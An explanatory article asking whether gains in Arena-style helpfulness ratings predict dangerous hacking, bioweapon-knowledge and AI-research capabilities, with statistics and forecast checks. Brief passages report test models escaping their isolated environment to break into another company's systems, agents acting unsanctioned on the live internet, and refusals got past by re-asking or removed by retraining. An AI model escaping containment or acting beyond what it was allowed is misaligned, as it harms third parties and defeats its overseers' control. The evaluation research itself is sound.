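# Do gains in general helpfulness ratings predict gains in dangerous AI capabilities?

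## What helpfulness ratings and dangerous-capability tests measure

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, measure each new model's helpfulness by asking people which of two answers they prefer and combining many thousands of these choices into a rating. They also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that could enable a catastrophe, mainly breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or working for long stretches without supervision. Helpfulness ratings cost little and take days, while dangerous-capability evaluations require specialists and sometimes laboratories, and the slowest take months.

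Before each release, a developer must decide whether to spend the remaining time testing the new model for dangerous capabilities. Company safety policies and some laws set their own triggers for these tests. If helpfulness ratings predicted dangerous capabilities well enough, developers could use them as a screening metric, an easy measurement that determines whether the more demanding tests must be run. A small gain in ratings would then be a reason to skip those tests.

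### How votes become a rating

The best-known helpfulness rating comes from a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any request, and the site returns answers from two models without naming them. The visitor votes for one answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees the names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks for comparisons instead of a score for each answer because so many different people would struggle to apply one grading standard. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people.

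The scoring comes from chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early post by the research group that started the site, introduced the Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the predicted chance that a voter prefers it is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's expected win rate to about 64%, 200 points to about 76%, and 400 points to about 91%. Arena calculates the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the values that make the votes it received most probable. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The site first used the chess version, which updates ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That weighting makes sense for a player who is improving, but it is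 less suitable for Arena because most of the models on the site never change.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Arena multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them resemble chess ratings, a step it describes as cosmetic. The differences near the top are often small. On the sample leaderboard in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the rankings, 63 points separate first place from tenth, so voters would prefer the leader to the tenth model only 59% of the time. The margins of error on individual ratings range from 6 to 16 points either way. A 2026 list from Arena has Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505, so voters would prefer each about half the time.

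The votes reflect what visitors ask. In Chiang and colleagues' data, conversations averaged 1.3 turns and requests averaged about 95 tokens (word fragments). When Arena sorted 50,000 requests by topic, the topics included role-play, story writing and programming advice. Voters can also prefer an answer that is wrong or harmful. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that pairwise preference was a poor proxy for clinical safety.

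Rising user standards distort comparisons less than they distort satisfaction scores. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change. Users had become harder to please, but they still agreed on which answer was better. Over the same period, the available models improved so much that one from August 2024 would have an expected score of 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of roughly 220 rating points. Yet "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so a developer who tracked only user satisfaction would have seen no progress.

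Companies use the same method internally on a smaller scale. Paid testers or ordinary users compare the new model with the last one to produce a win rate. Developers also use people's recorded choices to train reward models, which learn to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people preferred. A reward model can grade millions of answers cheaply, so developers use it to train chatbots as well as to grade them. Because a chatbot can learn to raise its reward-model score without becoming more capable, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that its capabilities have improved. Developers can also tune chatbots to win public votes.

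### What it takes to test for danger

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. The primer stresses that this depends on who is using the model and what they already have.

To test hacking ability, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network named The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the test as a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI typically gives a recent model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each and counts the steps it completes. Nobody defends the network and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so success shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended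 systems but doesn't show how it would do against a good security team.

The computing is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of an attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85, so ten attempts cost less than $1,000. An earlier figure of $12,500 an attempt came from pricing every token at the output rate of a more expensive model, according to Crosley (2026), *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. The cost of the human work is harder to estimate. Experts have to design the network, and AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its shorter hacking tasks, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Testers also have to contain the models. CSIS recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of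 another company, Hugging Face. That August, AISI paused its own riskiest hacking tests after some of its test agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. It resumed most of the work in October, according to Crosley.

Biology has cheap tests and very expensive ones. The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the cheap ones. In it, a model reads about a laboratory experiment that needs troubleshooting and has to identify which factors matter (Cai 2025, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*). METR (2026), a research non-profit, estimates that the test cost $0.4 million to build, and developers can rerun it on every new model. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, so a high score no longer separates a worrying model from a harmless one. On a newer test about human pathogens, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found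 that the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other.

The expensive kind of test puts people in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work through tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best AI models of mid-2025 and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, against five of the 76 without. With only nine finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a later pooled analysis put the likely benefit on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Still, these results differ greatly from the question-and-answer scores, so a helpfulness rating might track one of these two measures of biological danger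 but not the other.

METR reports that that trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, too little time to run such a study for any single launch.

The usual measure of autonomous work is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run the model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve for how the model's success rate falls as the human time grows, and find where it crosses 50%. Measuring a longer horizon therefore requires longer tasks, and skilled people have to be timed on those too. The original tasks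 mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR needed longer ones as models improved.

Gains that look equal on this scale can differ a lot in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Tests closer to real AI research cost more to run. In one METR exercise (covered by The Decoder), six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimised heavily, and each could spend up to $10,000.

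### Ability and willingness

Most released chatbots have been trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses to write an attack program gets no marks for it, even if it could have written an excellent one. The low score then reflects the model's willingness, which can change quickly. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of its hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can often train the refusals away. Scale AI and several partners studied novices doing biosecurity tasks on a computer and found that refusals did not meaningfully keep them from most of the relevant information.

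Developers therefore often test versions that do not refuse, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, switched off. As a result, the two kinds of score usually describe different versions of a model, because the helpfulness rating comes from the public version and the danger score from one that few people outside the company use.

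Scores on dangerous-capability tests depend on the testers' effort as well as the model's willingness. Getting a model's best performance, known as elicitation, can involve better tools and prompts, further training or more computing time. A test with too little elicitation can miss much of a model's dangerous capability. AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the token budgets that hacking tests typically allow, and solved tasks that no model had solved before.

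### Three meanings of "predict"

Research on this subject often uses two statistics, rank correlation and prediction error. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of models by helpfulness rating matches their order by danger score. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. If five models fall in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, the usual (Spearman) rank correlation is still 0.9, although the top two may be the only pair a developer cares about. Prediction error is the difference between the forecast and the result, in the test's own units. If someone expects a model to complete 15 steps of a simulated attack and it completes 20, the error is five steps. A forecaster can rank the models correctly and still predict their scores badly.

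The statement that ratings predict danger can itself mean several things:

- The population claim is that, across all models, the better-rated ones tend to be more dangerous.
- The gain claim is that when a model gains in rating over its predecessor, it gains in dangerous ability too, and a bigger gain in one goes with a bigger gain in the other.
- The threshold claim is that a rating can show when a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards.

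The developer with two weeks to spare needs either the gain claim or the threshold claim to be true. The threshold claim is the most demanding because it requires a small prediction error at one particular level of danger. The findings on token budgets are already evidence against it, since the same model, with the same rating, can fall above or below that level depending on how much computing the testers allow.

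The population claim is much easier to believe. Cai observes that trends in biology tests are similar to those in other fields, and METR notes that many benchmark scores are highly correlated across domains. But any two measures that improve over time will correlate, and nearly everything about these models has improved over time.

A small calculation shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a model's rating is T + e and its danger score is T + f. T is a trend that depends only on the release date, while e and f are independent quirks of the particular model. Let T have a variance of 4 across the models in the sample (variance measures how spread out the values are) and let e and f each have a variance of 1. The two scores share only T, so their covariance is 4. Each has a total variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The correlation is

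4 / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8

which most researchers would call strong. Now take only models released on the same date. T is identical for all of them, the only differences left are e and f, and the correlation is zero.

The same is true of gains if releases come at even intervals. T rises by the same amount with each new model, so both scores usually rise, but a large jump in rating is no more likely than a small one to come with a large jump in danger. The developer could have forecast the danger just as well from the release dates. The correlation also depends on how many years the researcher covers, even if the models themselves are no different. Doubling the span of a steady trend raises the variance of T from 4 to 16, which lifts the correlation to 16/17, or 0.94. Halving the original span lowers the correlation to 0.5.

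In real models, general ability probably links the two scores as well as release date. Some models released in the same month are bigger or better trained than others, and a generally more capable model may well be both nicer to talk to and better at hacking. If this shared ability had a variance of 1 among models of the same date, on top of the independent quirks, the two scores would correlate at 1/2 among those models. Only comparing models of about the same age, or comparing gains in one score with gains in the other, can show how large the shared part is.

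## The 2024 study that compared chat ratings and weapons knowledge with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) published some of the earliest statistics that bear on whether chat ratings track dangerous knowledge, although they were studying a different question. They suspected that AI companies could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, so they checked which "safety" tests improve as models become more capable. These tests included the Arena rating, which they treated as a test of how well models follow human preferences, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They correlated each with general ability but did not report the correlation between the two.

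### How the study measured general ability

Ren and colleagues began with a table of models' scores on twelve standard benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a text). They rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

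They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component, and they used it as the general capability score. If B is the rescaled table and w the list of weights, whose squares add up to 1, then model i has the score

score(i) = B(i,1)·w(1) + B(i,2)·w(2) + … + B(i,12)·w(12)

For the 26 chat models, the first component captured 70.8% of the total variance in the 12 columns, each of which had a variance of 1. One score per model therefore preserved most of the differences between models. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

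Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test. The correlation was 62.1% (0.621) for the Arena rating and 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions. They call both figures high because two ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average.

Comparing the Arena rating's 62.1% with the 67.5% makes its link to general ability look stronger than it is. The 67.5% is for pairs of single benchmarks, whereas the general score combines twelve benchmarks and is less noisy, so most tests correlate with it more strongly. Eleven of the twelve benchmarks correlated with the general score at 80% to 90%. Those figures are a little inflated because each benchmark is part of the score, but GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that is not part of it, still reached 77.7%. The Arena rating's 62.1% is on the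 low side compared with these figures. Squaring it gives 0.39, so general ability accounts for about two fifths of the variation in Arena ranks.

An AI model grades the answers in MT-Bench, so it isn't strictly a helpfulness rating. AI judges and human voters can disagree a good deal. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared several rankings made by AI judges with the Arena leaderboard and found an average Kendall correlation of 0.48, which means about 74% of model pairs were in the same order on both. The 62.1% is therefore the figure to use for people's preferences.

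### What WMDP measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists first worked out how an attacker might proceed, from planning to release in biology and from reconnaissance to exploitation in hacking. They then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

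A public test that contained real weapons instructions would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and they removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. They say a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into the steps for making a weapon.

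The correlations with general ability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. They are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher score means a safer model, and a model that answers more WMDP questions correctly therefore gets a lower score. The more capable models knew considerably more hazardous material.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, was about as good a predictor as the general capability score. It correlated with biology knowledge at 91.1% (with the sign reversed again) and with the Arena rating at 61.5%. One could have ranked these models' hazardous knowledge quite accurately from their training compute alone, without testing them.

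### What the figures allow

It is tempting to chain the two results together: ratings go with ability, ability goes with hazardous knowledge, so ratings go with hazardous knowledge. Correlations don't have to chain in this way, but they do limit each other. Let a be the correlation between rating and general ability, and b the correlation between hazardous knowledge and general ability. Each quantity, put on a standard scale, splits into a part that follows general ability G and a remainder that does not:

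rating = a·G + √(1−a²)·u

knowledge = b·G + √(1−b²)·v

The correlation between rating and knowledge is then

ab + r·√((1−a²)(1−b²))

where r is the correlation between the remainders u and v. Nobody has reported r, but it must lie between −1 and 1, and these two extremes give the lowest and highest possible answers. The formula works for rank correlations too, because a rank correlation is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks.

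For biology, a is 0.621 and b is 0.875. The product ab is 0.543 and √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) is 0.379, so the correlation lies between 0.16 and 0.92.

| Part of WMDP | Correlation with general ability, sign turned round | Possible correlation with Arena rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.16 to 0.92 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.05 to 0.96 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.13 to 0.93 |

These ranges are very wide. If both scores follow a bell curve and two of the models are picked at random, the one with the higher Arena rating also scores higher on hazardous biology knowledge about 55% of the time at the bottom of the range and 88% at the top. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation is 0.54 and this happens about 69% of the time.

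We might expect r to be somewhat positive because voters like answers that are full of facts, and a model with an unusually good memory for facts would also do well on WMDP. But a developer can deliberately reduce a model's weapons knowledge without making it much worse at chat. Li and colleagues' CUT method, which makes a model "unlearn" hazardous material, lowered WMDP scores significantly while mostly preserving results on MMLU and MT-Bench. If only one company used such a method, its model could be as pleasant to talk to as its rivals' models but know much less about weapons.

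The ranges also assume that both correlations were calculated on the same models, but Ren and colleagues left chat models without an Arena rating out of the Arena calculation, and they don't say how many remained. If 20 did, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.621 would run from about 0.25 to 0.83. The bottom of the possible range stays above zero only if the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1. With correlations of 0.25 and 0.875, they add up to 0.83, so the figures don't strictly rule out a negative relation between ratings and hazardous knowledge, though a positive one is much more likely.

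### Small models and exam questions

All 26 chat models were open models that anyone could download, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen-1.5. Ren and colleagues mostly excluded closed models because the study's software needed the models' internal probabilities. When they added GPT-4o in an appendix, it scored clearly above every open model. The study's main correlations therefore don't cover the strongest models of 2024, which were the most likely to be near a capability threshold.

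The models also ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Size can create a correlation across models in the same way as a shared trend over time. Almost any test, whether a conversation or a virology exam, will separate a tiny model from one 360 times larger. A developer who compares a new model with the previous one is judging a much smaller difference. If the spread in general ability were a third as wide and the scatter around it stayed the same, the Arena correlation with general ability would fall from 0.62 to about 0.26, and the biology correlation from 0.875 to about 0.52. The correlation between Arena rating and biology knowledge could then be anywhere from −0.70 to 0.96, so the developer could conclude almost nothing about how the two are related.

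Recent models have similar scores on WMDP. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), three of four open models scored between 83.2% and 86.4% on the biology part, with margins of error of about two points each, and the fourth scored 78.1%. Chemistry scores varied a little more, from 64.6% to 76.5%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that every frontier model it covered beat human experts on the chemistry questions, and described the test as saturated across model families and sizes. Because the scores are so similar, even a rating that predicted them perfectly would be little help in identifying which model to worry about.

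Another weakness is that WMDP tests only knowledge, which can improve without the skill to use it. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier showed more knowledge of cybersecurity theory than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but posed no greater risk on practical hacking exercises. General science questions can also be misleading. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, includes a bank of 3,773 chemistry and biology questions. Claude 3 Haiku scored 16.8 points lower on a subset of 138 "enabling" questions than on the whole bank, and the much newer Kimi K3 scored 14.8 points lower.

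Ren and colleagues found less uniform results outside WMDP. On the five parts of CybersecEval2, a suite of cybersecurity tests, the correlations with general ability ranged from −85.8% to +40.4%. The +40.4% figure comes from a part that counts safe responses, so it reflects willingness as well as ability. If a danger test correlated with general ability at 0.5, its correlation with the Arena rating could be anywhere between −0.37 and 0.99.

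The WMDP correlations may be higher than the Arena correlation partly because WMDP's format is closer to that of the tests that define general ability. WMDP is multiple choice, as are eight of the twelve benchmarks behind the general capability score, while Arena voters read free-form answers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) scored 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI, predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

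### Later studies of preferences and benchmarks

Since 2024 researchers have repeated parts of this analysis, though none of the studies described here compares people's chat preferences with a dangerous-capability evaluation. Researchers have again found a link between general ability and scores on some safety tests. Desai and colleagues found that more capable models scored lower on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour, and their overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

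*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of human preferences with benchmark scores, by number of tests. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared answers from Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5, in about 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. The study also tested the same models on 160 benchmarks. Scores on most benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences. The exceptions included safety and adversarial prompts, where preference for a model's answers tended to fall as its benchmark scores rose.

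But there were only four models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Two unrelated rankings of four models agree perfectly one time in 24, and these four differed mainly in size, so anything that improves with size would correlate with anything else that does. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how easily a small sample can mislead. Two of the safety tests they examined seemed to be negatively related across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

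*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used a broader table of 60 models and 44 tasks, and 13 of the models also had Arena ratings. The correlation with the Arena rating depended heavily on how the table was reduced to one number per model. A plain average of task scores gave about 0.86. An average of eight underlying skills, extracted by factor analysis (which keeps only the variation that tasks share), gave 0.73. When the skills were extracted with principal component analysis, the family of methods Ren and colleagues used, the correlation dropped to 0.28 and was not statistically reliable. Replacing 0.621 with 0.28 in the range calculation for biology would give −0.22 to 0.71, while replacing it with 0.86 would give 0.51 to almost 1. So the choice between two reasonable summaries of the same benchmarks matters more than anything Ren and colleagues could have settled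 with their 26 models.

Maimon and colleagues also compared individual skills with Arena ratings. General language understanding and factual answers in specialist fields correlated with high ratings, while graduate-level reasoning and numerical precision correlated only weakly. They attribute the weak correlation to voters preferring fluent, confident answers over ones that take effort to check. Thirteen models are too few to establish that explanation, but it would matter for dangerous capabilities, because troubleshooting an experiment or finding a flaw in software depends on the skills that voters seem to overlook.

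Smaller studies in other languages suggest that people prefer models with the skills their conversations require. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), votes on Basque conversations had a correlation above 0.80 with average results on Basque benchmarks, but on average no correlation with results on Spanish benchmarks. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between Estonian speakers' preferences and an exam benchmark. Most Arena conversations are too short to show voters whether a model could sustain a long network attack.

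## The 2025 forecast of hacking and AI-research ability from Arena ratings

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used Arena ratings to predict how well future AI agents would do at hacking and AI research. Agents are models connected to software that lets them run commands and work through a task in many steps. The paper is the most direct test so far of whether chat ratings predict dangerous capabilities. Its forecasts, published in February 2025, included figures for January 2026 that can now be compared with real scores.

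### From release date to rating to score

The method has two steps. A straight line predicts the Arena rating of the leading models from the release date, and an S-shaped curve then turns that rating into a benchmark score:

rating = c + m·t

score = H / (1 + e^(−k·(rating − r₀)))

Here t is the release date and m is the number of rating points the leading models gain per year. H is the highest possible score, r₀ is the rating at which a model scores half of H, and k sets how steep the curve is. An S-curve suits a test with a fixed maximum because scores rise slowly while nearly every task is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left.

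Few leading models had scores on the agent tests, but many had Arena ratings, so Pimpale and colleagues could estimate the first step from more data than the second. Ratings and release dates are also public for models whose developers don't disclose training compute.

A simplified version with two models for each step shows how a prediction works. In the study's data, GPT-4 Turbo has a rating of 1256 and a release date of November 2023, and o1 has a rating of 1335 and a release date of December 2024. That is a gain of 79 points in 407 days, or about 71 a year. Extending the line to 1 January 2026 gives a rating of 1409. For the second step, Claude 3 Opus, rated 1247, solved 5% of the tasks on the hacking test Cybench, and o1-mini, rated 1306, solved 15%. The S-curve through those two points, with a maximum of 1, has k = 0.0205 and r₀ = 1391. The predicted Cybench score is then

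1 / (1 + e^(−0.0205 × (1409 − 1391))) = 0.59

or 59%, close to the 55% that Pimpale and colleagues forecast from the full data for models run with little elicitation.

The result depends heavily on which models are used to fit the curve. If the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (rated 1284, with 20% on Cybench) replaces o1-mini, the same calculation gives 98%. Using more models makes the curve more stable, but none of the models that Pimpale and colleagues ran on Cybench scored above 20%, so the curve above that score was an extrapolation.

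### The check on older models

Pimpale and colleagues first tried their methods on 38 open models whose results they already had. They fitted curves to older models and used them to predict the scores of newer ones on six general benchmarks, which cover instruction following, exam questions, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning problem. They compared four predictors:

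| Predictor | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| General capability score | 0.068 |
| Arena rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

A perfect benchmark score is 1, so an error of 0.080 is eight percentage points. The error for Arena ratings was little more than half the error for release dates. If ratings and benchmark scores had risen together only because both improve with time, ratings would not have predicted the scores better than release dates did. However, the sample included models with 2 billion parameters and models with 141 billion, some of them released within months of each other, so almost any measure that reflects size would have predicted the scores better than release dates.

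The general capability score was again a first principal component, as in Ren and colleagues' work. Its R² (squared correlation) with the Arena rating was 0.74, which is a correlation of 0.86, well above the 0.62 that Ren and colleagues found with different models and benchmarks. On these 38 models, then, the Arena rating was largely a measure of general ability, which would explain why it predicted benchmark scores almost as well as the general score did.

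A real forecast is harder because the future model's rating must also be predicted. Pimpale and colleagues therefore tested six complete methods on the leading models. Two predicted the benchmark score directly from release date or training compute, and four first predicted a rating or a general capability score. Using release date to predict the rating gave a benchmark-score error of 0.095, while using training compute gave 0.197, the worst of the six. Both methods use the same kind of curve to convert rating to score, so the large difference suggests that compute predicted the leading models' ratings poorly.

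This check covered short periods, some only two months long, while the forecasts for January 2026 were made 11 months ahead. None of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous capability or requires a model to work as an agent. The check is good evidence that ratings followed general ability among these models, but far fewer results link ratings to hacking or AI-research ability.

### Ratings beside hacking and research scores

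Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" hacking contests, in which competitors find and exploit a weakness, for example in a website or a cipher, to reach a hidden piece of text. The hardest tasks took expert human teams nearly 25 hours, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026). METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in AI engineering, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that a score of 0 matches the performance of the code the model starts with and a score of 1 matches a human expert's result, so a model can score above 1.

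The third test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems from Python software projects. An AI would need to be good at repairing software to work unsupervised on AI research, though the skill isn't dangerous in itself.

Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified using a simple agent that could run commands on a Linux computer. They wrote no special instructions for Cybench. For RE-Bench, they used METR's published scores.

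Their data table lists the models' Arena ratings beside these scores, so we can calculate the kind of correlation that Ren and colleagues did not report. The rank correlation is 0.86 across the thirteen models with both a rating and a Cybench score, and 0.69 across the eight with both a rating and a RE-Bench score.

Nine of the 13 models came out between June and October 2024. Among those nine, the correlation between Arena rating and Cybench score is 0.70, so the link doesn't come only from newer models being better at everything. But with so few models, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.93. Leaving out the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, lowers the correlation to 0.56.

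This moderately supports the population claim, that better-rated models tend to be more dangerous. The evidence is weaker for the gain claim, that gains in ratings predict gains in dangerous capabilities. The table below compares some of the models with an earlier one from the same company.

| Earlier and later model | Change in Arena rating | Cybench | RE-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | +21 | 5% to 15% | 0.28 to 0.46 |
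| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | +16 | 15% to 20% | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o (August 2024) | +29 | 5% to 12.5% | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini | +18 | 5% to 5% | 0.28 to 0.19 |

The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated 21 points above Claude 3 Opus, which means voters would prefer it only 53% of the time, yet it solved three times as many hacking tasks. GPT-4o mini gained almost as many rating points over GPT-4 Turbo, but it solved no more hacking tasks and did worse at AI research. A developer who ran the expensive hacking and AI-research tests only after a rating gain of at least 25 points would have tested GPT-4o and skipped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the larger gain on both tests.

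Some of this could be luck, since 5% of Cybench is two tasks and 15% is six. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RE-Bench score also rose the most, so luck is a less likely explanation for its gain. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model rather than a true successor to GPT-4 Turbo. It shows that a chatbot can be pleasant to use and still be weak at hacking, but it is weaker evidence about what happens from one flagship model to the next.

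### The forecasts and the scores models reached

Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for models run with little elicitation, based on their own simple agent, and another for models run with strong elicitation, based on the best published scores. They made only the first forecast for RE-Bench, which had no published results with strong elicitation. The table compares these forecasts for January 2026 with the best scores Epoch AI found at the end of 2025. It also includes the median prediction from a survey in which 421 people, many of them working in AI, predicted scores on the same tests.

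| Test | Forecast, little elicitation | Forecast, strong elicitation | Median survey forecast | Best score by end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |

Both forecasts for Cybench were too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% in September 2025, according to TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous-capability benchmarks. The best score at the end of the year was 16 points above even the forecast for strong elicitation. *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 89% for single attempts. Anthropic uses only 35 of the 40 tasks, but Opus 4.5 would still have scored 78% if it had failed the other five.

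The same summary lists later scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Pimpale and colleagues had expected models with strong elicitation to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, before the interval began, although its perfect score covers only 35 of the 40 tasks and so guarantees only 87.5% on the full set. Public trackers can lag well behind such results. In spring 2026, TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* still listed 55% as the best Cybench score, which would have made the lower forecast look exactly right.

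The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was also too low, though the comparison is less straightforward. The score of 1.13 is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the same model 1.04. Google left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. That can't explain why the forecast was too low, because even if Gemini 3 Pro had made no progress on those two, a score of 1.04 on the other five would average 0.74 over all seven, still above the forecast.

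The number of attempts matters more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes giving the model 16 two-hour attempts and, on most tasks, counting the best one. The forecast assumed little elicitation, so part of the gap comes from Google's greater effort. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1, the level of a human expert, around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score about a year early, which is within the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years and so rules out very few dates.

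Progress continued in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 by Google's method. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's records to count each run as a success or a failure, a different measure from the forecast's. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 45% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 62% and Opus 4.6 in 97%.

On **SWE-bench Verified**, the forecast for strong elicitation was six points too high, the smallest error of the five. The lower forecast was probably far too low, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 73% in Epoch AI's runs. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the AI Futures Project also expected faster progress. It had predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%. Some problems may be faulty or nearly impossible, as only 87% had been solved even once across all the models Epoch AI had run. If so, a forecast curve that climbs towards 100% will overshoot.

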